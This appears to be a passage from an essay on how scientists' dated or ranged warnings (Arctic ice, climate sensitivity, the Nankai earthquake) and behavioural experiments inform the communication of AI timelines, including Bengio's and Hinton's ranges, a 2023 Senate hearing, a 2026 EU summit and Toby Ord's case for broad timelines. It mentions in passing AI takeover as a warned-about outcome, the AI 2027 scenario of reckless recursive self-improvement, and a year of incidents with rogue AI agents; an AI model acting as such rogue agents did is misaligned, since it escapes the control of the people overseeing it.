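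In September 2016 the ice shrank to about 4.1 million square kilometres, which tied with 2007 for the second-lowest extent on record. In September 2025 the minimum was about 4.6 million, and the record low was still the 3.4 million set in 2012. All of Wadhams' dates had failed by a wide margin, as had Maslowski's range, which ended in 2019.

Maslowski's failed forecast shows that a range can still be wrong if it is too narrow. According to a study that Climate Lab Book describes, natural swings in the weather and the ocean spread the date of the first ice-free summer over about 20 years, even with no uncertainty about the warming itself. Maslowski's range covered six years. By comparison, Bengio's "5 to 20 years" looks rather bold, because it covers only fifteen years for an event with no satellite record and no agreed definition.

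The panel's 2007 wording probably put the loss of Arctic summer sea ice too late, though it has not been proven wrong. Climate Lab Book pointed out in 2016 that more ice had melted than the models projected. By 2021 the panel thought it likely that the Arctic would be practically ice-free in at least one September before 2050. A reader who made plans in 2007 based on "the latter part" of the century could have decades less to prepare than they expected.

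Opponents of climate policy cited Wadhams's missed dates. Bastasch, in *The Arctic Was Supposed To Be Ice-Free In 2016*, quoted his email after the 2016 minimum and compared it with the remaining ice. Bastasch kept the word "probably" in the quotation, but it did not spare Wadhams the criticism. He also wrote "experts", in the plural and in quotation marks, which turned one man's dates into evidence against a whole profession. Another sceptic, Briggs, went through the successive dates to argue that scientists do not correct themselves. These writers could not criticise the panel's range in the same way, because the latter part of the century was still in the future in 2016.

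Other scientists had been correcting Wadhams all along. Jennifer Francis of Rutgers University called an ice-free summer in 2016 "highly unlikely" and thought 2030 to 2050 more plausible. None of the 40 forecasting groups in that year's joint exercise expected even a record low. Scientists who reviewed his August interview for Science Feedback's *Analysis of "Next year or the year after"* (2016) found no proper argument for the claim in it or in his published papers. These corrections reached far fewer people than the dates did, and Wadhams kept his audience. Briggs found a 2021 interview in which he was introduced as a world-recognised authority and gave no new date.

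The missed dates are hard to connect with any change in policy. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, three months after one of Wadhams' deadlines had passed with millions of square kilometres of sea ice remaining. Bastasch and Briggs may have made some readers more opposed to later action, but their articles are only evidence of what opponents said, and we can't tell from them how many people were persuaded.

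### Climate sensitivity

A third warning, about climate sensitivity, kept its wide range for four decades. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change repeated that range, with one brief departure, until 2021.

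| Report | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| Intergovernmental panel, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Intergovernmental panel, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| Intergovernmental panel, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | None |
| Intergovernmental panel, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 °C | 3 °C |

The range is in degrees, but it contains a timeline. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same warming, so the concentration that eventually brings 2 °C is

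280 × 2^(2/S) parts per million,

where 280 is the level before industry and S is the sensitivity. With S at 4.5 the answer is 381 parts per million, which the air reached around 2006. With S at 1.5 it is 706. The level in 2025 was about 427 and was rising by roughly 2.5 a year, so 706 would arrive in the 2130s. For an official asking when the world would be committed to 2 °C, Charney's range therefore meant "at some time between 2006 and the 2130s". The 2021 range cuts this to between about 2013 and 2050. The sum ignores other greenhouse gases and the cooling effect of air pollution, but it shows how a fairly modest range in one quantity can become an enormous one in years.

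Charney's range has held up very well. The 2021 range falls within it, and the best estimate is again 3 °C. Repeating the range was also harmless, because a range in degrees doesn't depend on when it is stated, as "5 to 20 years" does.

Better knowledge only partly explains why the range lasted. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues examined its history in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), when it was nearly twenty years old and climate science had changed greatly. They found that scientists had kept the numbers but changed what they meant, including which models they summarised and how much expert judgement they contained. The stable range helped groups such as modellers, writers of official assessments and policy advisers work together, while each group could interpret it in its own way. In a handbook chapter, Lahn describes it as a particularly stable "boundary object",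 a concept that different communities can share without agreeing on every detail.

In the terms used for AI timelines, the range was imprecise from the start. It was also somewhat vague, because for years it was unclear how likely the true value was to fall inside it. The later assessments fixed the vagueness by attaching a chance of at least two in three. "5 to 20 years" could follow a similar course. Hinton said in Las Vegas that most experts gave that range, and a phrase many people can agree on has uses largely unrelated to its accuracy.

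Governments began negotiating without waiting for a narrower range. Demeritt (2001), in *The Construction of Global Warming*, called the speed at which climate science became a diplomatic consensus "remarkable, if not unprecedented". He attributed it partly to the heat wave and drought that struck North America in 1988, and to James Hansen, the NASA scientist who told Congress that year that he was 99% sure warming had already begun. Hansen's statement was precise, but it did not address the size of future warming. In 1992, when the official range was exactly as wide as in 1979, governments signed a climate convention under which a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone measures.

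Later events fit even less well with the idea that a wide range delays action. In 2007 the panel raised the lower end to 2 °C, but the Copenhagen summit in 2009 failed to produce a binding treaty. In 2013 the panel put the lower end back to 1.5 °C and withdrew its best estimate, and the Paris Agreement followed in 2015. This does not mean that vaguer science makes better treaties, but if the wide range had been the main obstacle, agreement should have been easier to reach in 2009 than in 2015. Jasanoff writes in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge* that scholars of environmental politics had long assumed that uncertainty produces disarray and that scientific agreement makes action easier. By that assumption, she argues, climate change should have been an easy case well before Copenhagen.

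Signing a treaty was easier than cutting emissions, which kept rising for decades after 1992. The range may have caused some of the delay, since anyone who wanted to wait could quote 1.5 °C. But the cost of giving up coal and oil would have slowed governments anyway, and we can't know how they would have responded if Charney had said only "3 °C". Van der Sluijs and co-authors (2010) argued instead that the drive to present a consensus kept scientific and political dissent from getting enough attention, and that it hindered a full political debate about climate in the Netherlands. On their account, wider or more varied statements would have helped.

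### The Nankai Trough earthquake

In Japan's earthquake warning, the number of years stays fixed and the probability changes. The Nankai Trough is a trench off Japan's Pacific coast where one tectonic plate slips beneath another. Fortune (2025) reported that it has produced megaquakes every 100 to 200 years over the past 1,400 years, most recently in 1946. A government committee publishes the probability of another within 30 years. The figure was 60 to 70% in 2013, 70% in 2014, 70 to 80% in 2018 and about 80% in January 2025, according to Xinhua's *Japan govt panel raises Nankai Trough megaquake probability to 80%* (2025).

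The committee's 30-year window moves forward with every update, as Hinton's did when he repeated "5 to 20 years" in Las Vegas, but the committee also recalculates the probability. Strain builds up between the plates, so the chance of the earthquake in the next 30 years rises until it comes, and the public can see that the experts have taken the waiting time into account. Headlines still add some drama. Xinhua's headline described the figure as being raised to 80%, although the previous range already went up to 80%.

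On September 26, 2025, the committee replaced "about 80%" with a range, which Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) gives as 60 to 94.5% or higher. The old calculation had relied on records of how far past earthquakes lifted the ground at one port, Muroto. Critics had objected that the historical documents were ambiguous and that construction work might have altered the ground there, according to The Asia Business Daily. The new range allows for errors in those measurements. The committee also published a second range, 20 to 50%, from a method that considers only the intervals between earthquakes and that Japan uses for most other trenches. It had difficulty choosing between the methods. The committee had never before listed two probabilities for the trough, according to JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025).

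The ranges do not overlap, and the relative gap between them is wider in annual terms. Spread evenly over 30 years, a 20% chance is about 0.7% a year and a 94.5% chance is about 9% a year. If a city needed five years to strengthen its schools, the chance of the earthquake striking first would be between 4% and 38%.

The committee did not change its advice. Both ranges fall in the highest of its three official risk classes, and it said the revision did not mean the danger had grown. Its head said an earthquake "could occur at any time" and urged people to keep preparing, according to The Star's *Japan gov't panel revises chance of megaquake in Nankai Trough* (2025).

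Tokyo Weekender reported that local politicians were unhappy. Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, objected to the large discrepancy between the methods, which he called "extremely confusing" for citizens. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, was concerned about imprecision, and worried that the wider figures could make people less ready for a disaster. The unemployment experiments suggest that a range does little harm to trust when it surrounds one agreed estimate. They don't show the same for two ranges that contradict each other, which is closer to what the public now hears about AI. Christiano talks about the next year or two, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey talks about 2050.

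It is an open question whether the mayors correctly predicted how people would react. Answering it would require counting the households that had stored water or fixed their furniture to the wall before and after September 2025, ideally both in towns that face the trough and in towns that do not. The committee still gives simple figures where it thinks the data allow them. In January 2026 it raised the probability of a great earthquake off Nemuro, in the far north, from around 80% to around 90%, according to Jiji Press' *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026).

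The earthquake has not happened, so the forecast is still unresolved. It would be hard to prove wrong in any case, because the first official figure, 60 to 70%, left at least a 30% chance that no earthquake would happen. People who remember that figure may still feel misled if the trough is quiet when 2043 begins.

### What four chosen cases cannot establish

These four cases are not a random sample of dated scientific warnings. Hinton's forecast and Wadhams' dates are famous because they failed, and the climate sensitivity range is famous because it lasted. Forecasts that named a year and proved right are missing, as are those that failed without anyone noticing, which may well be the most common kind. The cases can show that a hedge sometimes disappears or that opponents sometimes use a missed date, but not how often either happens.

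Warnings with different formats also differed in almost every other way. The short deadlines came from individuals talking to an audience or a newspaper, while the widest ranges came from committees that had months to argue over the wording. If the committees kept their credibility better, the reason could be the range, the slower procedure, or that a committee is harder to mock than an individual such as Hinton, who compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote. The stakes ranged from a choice of career to the flooding of a coast. American opponents of climate policy had a political reason to keep bringing up Wadhams' dates, while no comparable group in Japan gains when a predicted earthquake doesn't happen.

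The Arctic ice forecasts come closest to a fair comparison, because Wadhams, Maslowski and the intergovernmental panel were all forecasting roughly the same event. But Wadhams' dates were poor forecasts by the standards of his own field, so their failure is weak evidence of how a well-founded single date would have fared. None of the four cases involves a wide range from one famous person who can be quoted, photographed and asked again the next year, the combination that makes the AI warnings unusual.

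## Experiments on whether uncertain timing weakens support for action

Unlike the historical cases, an experiment can change a warning's wording while keeping everything else the same. The closest such experiment on AI is Menon and Zhang's survey, which compared a control group with three groups who read that AI would bring job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060.

The survey described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) ran in March 2024, so the forecast dates were about 2, 6 and 36 years away. Each message described experts who predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, from software engineering to nursing. Respondents then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry, and gave their views on policies such as limits on automation.

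Only the 2060 message significantly increased worry about job loss. People who read the nearer dates were slightly more anxious, but the difference could be due to chance. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. People who read about AI's rapid progress also expected automation somewhat sooner.

The survey found no change in support for the policies from any message, but this rules out only large effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. For a policy that half the public supports, that is about 8 percentage points. If a nearer date had raised support by 4 points, the survey would probably have missed it.

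A bigger problem is that an experiment can't show whether timing strengthens or weakens a warning's effect on support for policy if the warning has no such effect, just as a trial of a useless drug can't find the best dose. Zhang had found a similar lack of effect in three earlier experiments. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

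The survey compared single dates, not ranges, and asked only about jobs. People can prepare for unemployment by saving money or learning a trade, but they can do very little on their own about an AI takeover, so they may want the government to do more about it. Opinion may also have changed since 2024. In February and March 2026, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US adult citizens found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

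Even so, the survey is some evidence against the common worry that wide timeline ranges weaken support for action. If Americans support retraining about equally whether AI threatens jobs in two years or in 36, a range that includes some late years probably won't reduce their support.

### Games with an uncertain danger point

Economists have used games played for real money to study uncertainty about disasters. The best-known results come from Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, who wanted to know why countries that agree they should avoid dangerous climate change do too little to prevent it.

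In their game, ten students could each buy up to 20 chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the pool fell short of a danger point, every player lost €15.

Suppose everyone knows that the danger point is 150 chips. If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the pool holds 135, and the tenth player must also buy 15 to bring it to 150. Those chips cost €6, since ten are cheap and five are expensive. Buying them earns the player €0.75 from the pool and avoids a loss of €15, which leaves the player €9.75 better off than buying none. No player therefore gains by breaking a promise to buy 15 chips, as long as the others keep theirs.

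If the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range has a one-in-a-hundred chance of making the difference, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the €0.05 from the pool, a player gets back an average of €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The group gets back €2, since all ten players benefit equally. Everyone would be better off if everyone bought all 20 chips, but each player does better by leaving the €1 chips to the others.

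By the same calculation, an expensive chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer when the range is w chips wide, which equals the €1 price when w is 15.8. Cooperation should therefore survive when the range is narrower than that and fail when it is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students, using five versions of the game with the same average danger point.

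| Danger point | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 for certain; 1 had a 7% chance |

Cooperation collapsed almost exactly where the theory predicted. Every group failed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, and widening it further to 100 made little difference.

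Players also kept their pledges less often when the danger point was uncertain. When it was exact, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. That share fell to 80% for the range of 145 to 155, and to 18% for the range of 100 to 200. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports that players facing the widest range proposed higher group targets than those who knew the danger point, 166 chips on average against 152, but then bought 77, about half of what the other groups bought. The 2014 results for the exact point and the widest range match these earlier ones so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they don't count as a replication.

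Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have the same harmful effect. In another version of the experiment in the 2012 paper, players knew that the danger point was 150 but not whether missing it would cost them €10, €20 or something in between, and all ten groups reached 150.

The analogy with AI timelines is loose because the danger point in these games is an amount of effort, not a date. The games are a better match for uncertainty about how much safety work, or how strict a limit on AI, would be enough. A government that doesn't know this has the same reason as the students to leave the hardest part to others.

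The dividing line also moves with the stakes, so the games don't show that a wide range always prevents cooperation. If the loss had been €95 instead of €15, the line would have been at a width of 100 chips, and in theory the players could have cooperated even with the widest range. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has far more than €15 at stake. But if a player believed there was only a 10% chance of losing the €95, the expected loss would be €9.50 and the line would drop to 10 chips. On this reasoning, doubt about whether AI is dangerous at all may weaken cooperation more than doubt about the danger point.

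In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg and colleagues found that every group succeeded when players knew the danger point. Uncertainty about that point generally reduced cooperation, most of all when players also didn't know how likely each possible value was. Bengio gave a probability with his range and Hinton did not, so by analogy governments would find it harder to act together on Hinton's.

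Rocha and colleagues (2019) ran a fishing game with 256 Colombian fishers who, unlike the students, cooperated more when thresholds were uncertain. People who make their living from a shared resource may be more careful near an unknown limit than students playing for pocket money.

### A game with an uncertain end

Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, made the deadline uncertain instead, which is much closer to the situation with AI. Students in Brussels played in groups of six. Each started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each round. If the fund held 120 when the game ended, everyone kept what they had left. If it held less, they had a 90% chance of losing it. A fair share was 20 units.

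Some groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. Others knew only that, from round 8 on, a virtual die would give the game a one-in-three chance of ending after each round. In the most uncertain version, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round from round 6 on. All three versions lasted ten rounds on average, and the players knew that.

The most uncertain version of the game happens to resemble the curve fitted to Bengio's range, with rounds in place of years. Games can't end before round 6, they last ten rounds on average, and about 3.5% would run past round 20.

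If every player pays 2 units a round, the fund reaches 120 in exactly ten rounds. That pace works when the game is certain to last ten rounds. In the most uncertain version, the game reaches round 10 only if it continues after each of four die throws, which has a 41% chance. To be safe, the group has to reach 120 by round 6, which means paying 20 units a round instead of 12. The total cost is the same, but a player who pays early can't be sure that the others will pay their share.

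Uncertainty did lead groups to contribute earlier. They paid more in the first five rounds the less certain the end was, whether or not they reached the target.

Paying earlier did not make the groups more successful, however. More than 65% of groups reached the target when they knew when the game would end, and about as many did with moderate uncertainty, but fewer did in the most uncertain version. Each version had only 12 to 15 groups, so a difference of two or three groups could easily be chance. As uncertainty grew, more players paid well over or well under their fair share. In the successful groups that did not know when the game would end, players tended to pay more after the others had paid more, a pattern that did not appear when the end was known.

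If governments reacted like these students, "5 to 20 years" would make some of them start sooner than "10 years" would, while others would let the early starters pay. This is quite different from the collapse in the games with an uncertain danger point. One likely reason is that the Brussels players always knew 120 units would be enough. With AI, governments don't know how much action would be enough, so they face uncertainty about both the amount and the timing.

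The students also had nothing to gain from waiting for information, because they learned nothing in any round about when the game would end. Officials do have a reason to delay, because in a year they will know more about AI and may choose a better rule.

### Numbers, words and the wish to wait

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) directly measured officials' willingness to wait. The 407 participants were mostly US military officers of about colonel rank, along with foreign officers and civilian officials. They read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, and rated their support for going ahead and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale. Some read the chances in words, such as "likely", and others in numbers, such as 65%.

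The experiment found less support for action when estimates were given in numbers instead of words, although many intelligence agencies avoid numbers for fear that their apparent rigour will push leaders into action. Among 199 officials who read one version of the hostage case, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In a second sample of 208 officials, who read several scenarios, overall support for acting was only 0.10 lower with numbers, a difference small enough to be chance. Among 1,458 members of the public recruited online, it was 0.45 lower.

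It's unclear how this applies to AI warnings. Numbers made people warier of a hostage rescue, which is a gamble. A senator who sees an AI law as a sensible precaution may see delay as the gamble, so numbers could make them more willing to pass the law. A senator who sees the law as a gamble with the country's technological lead may react as the officers did, and ask for another study on hearing "10%" instead of "a high risk". In the experiments on trust, experts generally fared better with numbers than with vague words, so a scientist who states a probability may gain some credibility but make the warning seem somewhat less urgent.

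Friedman and colleagues also asked people to estimate probabilities themselves. Those who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who answered in words, especially if they were already poor judges. An official who turns "5 to 20 years" into a planning date could become overconfident in the same way. This overconfidence may be easy to reduce. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

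### A later date, a wider range and an unclear statement

The experiments tested late dates, wide ranges and vague statements separately, although critics of "5 to 20 years" often treat the three as a single fault. No experiment varied the width of a range of years in a warning about AI.

| Study | What varied | Effect on action |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | The expected date | No detectable change in policy support |
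| Barrett and Dannenberg | The spread of the danger point, with the same average | Cooperation collapsed beyond a narrow range |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | The spread of the end date, with the same average | Earlier but less equal payments, and possibly fewer successes |
| *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* | Whether players knew the probabilities | Less cooperation when they did not |
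| Friedman and colleagues | Words or numbers for the same probability | Less support for risky operations, more for waiting |

A later date is a fairly good reason to wait, but a wider range around the same date is a much weaker one, because it makes both early and late arrival more likely. Suppose a country needs seven years to set up a working system for inspecting AI developers. If the forecast is "9 to 11 years with 90% confidence", there is practically no chance that human-level AI will arrive before the system is ready. If it is "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence", the median is still about ten years, but the chance is about 20%, so the country should start sooner.

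A wide range also gives people who want to wait something to quote. It implies about a 17% chance that human-level AI is more than 15 years away, while the narrow range implies almost none. A finance minister who is mainly afraid of spending too early could reasonably care more about that 17%. We can't tell from the numbers alone which risk officials will notice, and an experiment would help most with that question.

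### A direct test

A direct test would give people the same warning from the same scientist and change only its timing. The warning should be about loss of control over AI, not jobs, and should clearly describe the event. Five groups would each read a version with different timing, and a sixth would read no warning.

| Message | Wording of the timing |
|---|---|
| Single date | In 10 years |
| Narrow range | Most likely in about 10 years, with a 90% chance of between 9 and 11 |
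| Wide range | Most likely in about 10 years, with a 90% chance of between 5 and 20 |
| Later date | Most likely in about 20 years, with a 90% chance of between 19 and 21 |
| Unclear statement | In the coming years, though it is hard to say when |

Comparing the narrow range with the wide one would isolate the effect of width. The narrow range and the later date both span two years, so a difference between those groups would be due to the date. Comparing the wide range with the unclear statement would show the effect of including numbers. Comparing it with the single date would show whether giving a wide range, as Bengio does, raises or lowers support for action.

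Each range needs a most likely year because the width of a range may affect the date people expect. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes earlier research in which people who were less certain about the size of a shared resource were more likely to overestimate it. One explanation is that people expect a wider spread to go with a higher average. Someone who hears "5 to 20 years" could therefore expect a later date than someone who hears "9 to 11". The survey should ask all respondents for their best guess of the year, to check whether an apparent effect of width is really an effect of the date.

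The warning also has to be persuasive, which Menon and Zhang's messages apparently were not. Researchers could first test several warnings without dates and keep one that raises support for a particular law, such as Hinton's proposal that developers prove their products safe before release. They should ask about that law and mention its costs, because 65% already want more regulation in general, which leaves little room for support to rise. Respondents could also decide whether to give part of their payment to a campaign for the law, so that supporting it costs them money.

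An experiment would need almost 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, or about 5 percentage points. Six groups would require about 9,400 people, nearly four times as many as Menon and Zhang surveyed. A sample of legislators' aides would be more relevant but much smaller. With 100 aides in each of two groups, researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which is slightly less than the gap in support for the hostage rescue.

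The most useful question to ask participants might be by what year the law should be in force. If people who read "5 to 20 years" mostly choose a year within the next five, they are preparing for the near end of the range. If they choose later years than people who read "9 to 11", the critics are right that a wide range gives people an excuse to wait.

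## How governments have used the ranges, and the argument over giving dates

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but senior politicians have heard several of these timelines directly from the scientists. Their responses are weaker evidence than a controlled trial, because a politician who acts after hearing a forecast may have done so for other reasons.

### The Senate hearing of July 2023

On July 25, 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard from Bengio, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Bengio testified that he and many other researchers now believed human-level AI could come within a few years or decades. He was especially worried that it could come in five years, because governments would need longer than that to prepare. Amodei gave a narrower warning, that in two to three years AI might supply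 the knowledge most people lack to make biological weapons.

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, used the shortest of these figures. He said in his opening statement that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. His remark left out the upper end of Amodei's range and the decades Bengio had given. Bengio had not given the senators a probability. His 90% figure came in August, in the first post he published on his website after testifying.

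That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose AI to get a licence from an independent body. Congress did not pass the plan. The two-year figure may have added to the senators' urgency, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already suggested licensing to the same subcommittee in May. The hearing shows that a senator noticed a near date, but not that the date led to the proposal.

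### Timing in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and is backed by about 30 governments. It is the most likely place for "5 to 20 years" to have become an official view, but the second edition, published in February 2026, covers only the period to 2030 and treats several courses as plausible. Progress could slow down, continue at about its recent rate, or speed up sharply if AI began to accelerate AI research. The first edition, from January 2025, recorded that experts disagreed about the pace even over the coming months and years, with some expecting slow advances and others extremely rapid ones.

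Bengio and his co-authors called the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for firm evidence may be unprepared when a risk appears suddenly. A wide timeline range creates the same difficulty, though they described the dilemma without giving years. The experts also made no policy recommendations, so an official can't take a deadline from their work. As with the climate panel, any one person's range, even the chairman's, is unlikely to appear in a text that many experts and governments have to accept.

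### The Dublin summit of November 2026

The leaders of the EU's 27 countries held their first dedicated discussion of AI in Dublin on November 13, 2026. In his invitation, European Council president António Costa gave "the rapid pace of AI development" as the reason for the discussion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). The agenda put competitiveness first and covered funding, red tape and guardrails, according to Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026). The leaders had invited Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, to discuss Europe's place in the industry, and Hinton to discuss safety, cybersecurity, employment and the wider effects on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026).

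Sanganee reported beforehand that Hinton would pass on Christiano's warning, including the 18-month figure that had frightened him. The headline on Burne's account of the day includes no date, so it is unclear whether the leaders heard it.

Afterwards, Costa called on Europe to adopt AI faster, depend less on foreign suppliers and invest more. Ursula von der Leyen, head of the European Commission, outlined plans for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, with about €30 billion of investment. She estimated that Europe's wider technological ambitions would need at least €500 billion. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted more investment and faster decisions, and announced a meeting of European technology leaders in Paris on December 2. On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation. He said the EU would discuss AI again in February 2027 and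 make its effect on society a central theme of a social summit that year. None of the remarks in Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) includes an AI timeline.

Zhao, Zhang and Gao (2026) reported in *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* that the meeting produced no new binding financial commitments. This is weak evidence about Hinton's influence, since the meeting was informal and also had to deal with the peace talks over Ukraine. Costa's remarks on supervision can't safely be credited to Hinton either. Stanciuc points out that the summit followed a year of incidents involving rogue AI agents, which gave the leaders a reason to discuss safety even without a forecast.

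The leaders' next date, February 2027, fits badly with Hinton's warning because it falls five months into the "year maybe" that he gave politicians in September. Macron was also in a hurry, but about investment. A leader who believes that powerful AI is close has reason to write rules quickly and to build computing centres quickly, and in Dublin most of the reported urgency was about building.

### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

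In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, spreading their probability over a wide span of years and planning for the whole span.

Ord argues partly from disagreement among experts. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI to become smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people whose forecasts fall outside it have almost no chance of judging the question better, and Ord thinks nobody can justify that assumption.

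Accounting for disagreement between forecasters can widen a range a great deal. Suppose an official gives equal weight to Bengio's 2023 range and to the median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, ignoring the difference between their target events. The middle 80% of the probability covers 11 years on the curve fitted to Bengio's range, but runs from about 2030 to 2100 in the combined forecast. It extends to 2100 because the experts' answers leave a 20% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never, which becomes 10% when their forecast gets half the weight.

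Ord's other argument is that the experts' own forecasts are already broad. In every leading estimate that Epoch AI collected in 2023, the 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, and his median date for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. Even he gives a one-in-ten chance that it will arrive after about 2050. Ord splits Kokotajlo's probability across US presidential terms, and the curve for Bengio's 2023 range can be split in the same way.

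| US presidential term | Kokotajlo | Bengio's 2023 range, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 7% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 37% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 31% |
| Later or never | 24% | 24% |

Kokotajlo gives four times as much probability to the current term as Bengio's curve does, but they agree on the chance of a wait beyond January 2037. Kokotajlo's reputation for short timelines comes from his estimate for the current term, and it obscures the chance he gives to that longer wait.

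Disagreement is an imperfect measure of ignorance, however. Amodei and Erdil were forecasting different events, which makes them look further apart than they are. Ord also wrote before November 2026, when Häggström and others shortened their timelines again. A broad forecast should move as evidence comes in. As Ord notes, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later since 2023 and Erdil's has moved earlier. Some of the disagreement Ord relies on may therefore be shrinking.

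### AI 2027 and the danger of naming a year

Ord also thinks that single years fail to communicate what forecasters mean. If Kokotajlo answered "four years", almost everyone would take him to mean three to five. Academics may intend a named year as a median, with an even chance of the event coming before or after it, but Ord observes that most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If the year then passes without the event, they dismiss the speaker, and perhaps everyone who shares the speaker's concerns.

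He expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's scenario about an AI company that recklessly sets off recursive self-improvement. A few years earlier, 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. By the time he and his co-authors wrote the scenario, his median had moved later, and they used 2027 to illustrate how things might go if they went fast. According to Forethought, many media outlets nevertheless reported the scenario as a sharp prediction, and a vast number of people heard of it.

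By Kokotajlo's own figures, there is a more than 70% chance that 2027 will end without the kind of AI he forecasts. If that happens, his title will look absurd even though his forecast will have done well. He is partly responsible for this, because headline writers can hardly be expected to treat the year in a title as a detail. *AI 2027 to 2050* would have been a more accurate title, but far fewer people would have read the scenario.

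### What an official does with "next year or in 25 years"

Ord imagines a smart policymaker finally understanding Kokotajlo's curve. She concludes that the experts have no idea when it will happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it is neither. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary.

A wide range is alarming for anyone hoping to influence a government, because a finance minister who hears "next year or in 25 years" has learned nothing that obliges her to act. She has hospital and pension bills to pay this year. AI inspectors would be a certain cost to her, while the benefit may go to a successor. If she plans for the late date and AI comes early, she will be hard to blame, because the late date was within the experts' own range.

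She may also have an honest reason to wait. Nine years before Ord wrote, large language models did not exist, and neither did transformers, the design they are built on. A detailed AI law from that time might have regulated the wrong technology. She could decide to learn more first, and a wider range suggests that there is more to learn. If she were given a single date, she would at least have to say whether she believed it.

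Ord also expects that many ministers would choose whichever timeline they preferred. He thinks they would be wrong to do so, like a mayor who hears of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year and carries on as if it won't. Uncertainty, he argues, means having to allow for every credible outcome. He also opposes waiting for the uncertainty to go away, because it probably won't until the events are upon us, and by then governments will have only the bluntest responses left.

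Bengio's distinction between caution in science and caution in decisions supports the same conclusion from a scientist's perspective. He added in the same 2023 post that the usual ways of reducing uncertainty aren't available, because nobody has experience with machines more intelligent than people and researchers can't run controlled trials of the future. A scientist who gives a wide range has therefore done her job, and deciding how to act on it is up to the minister.

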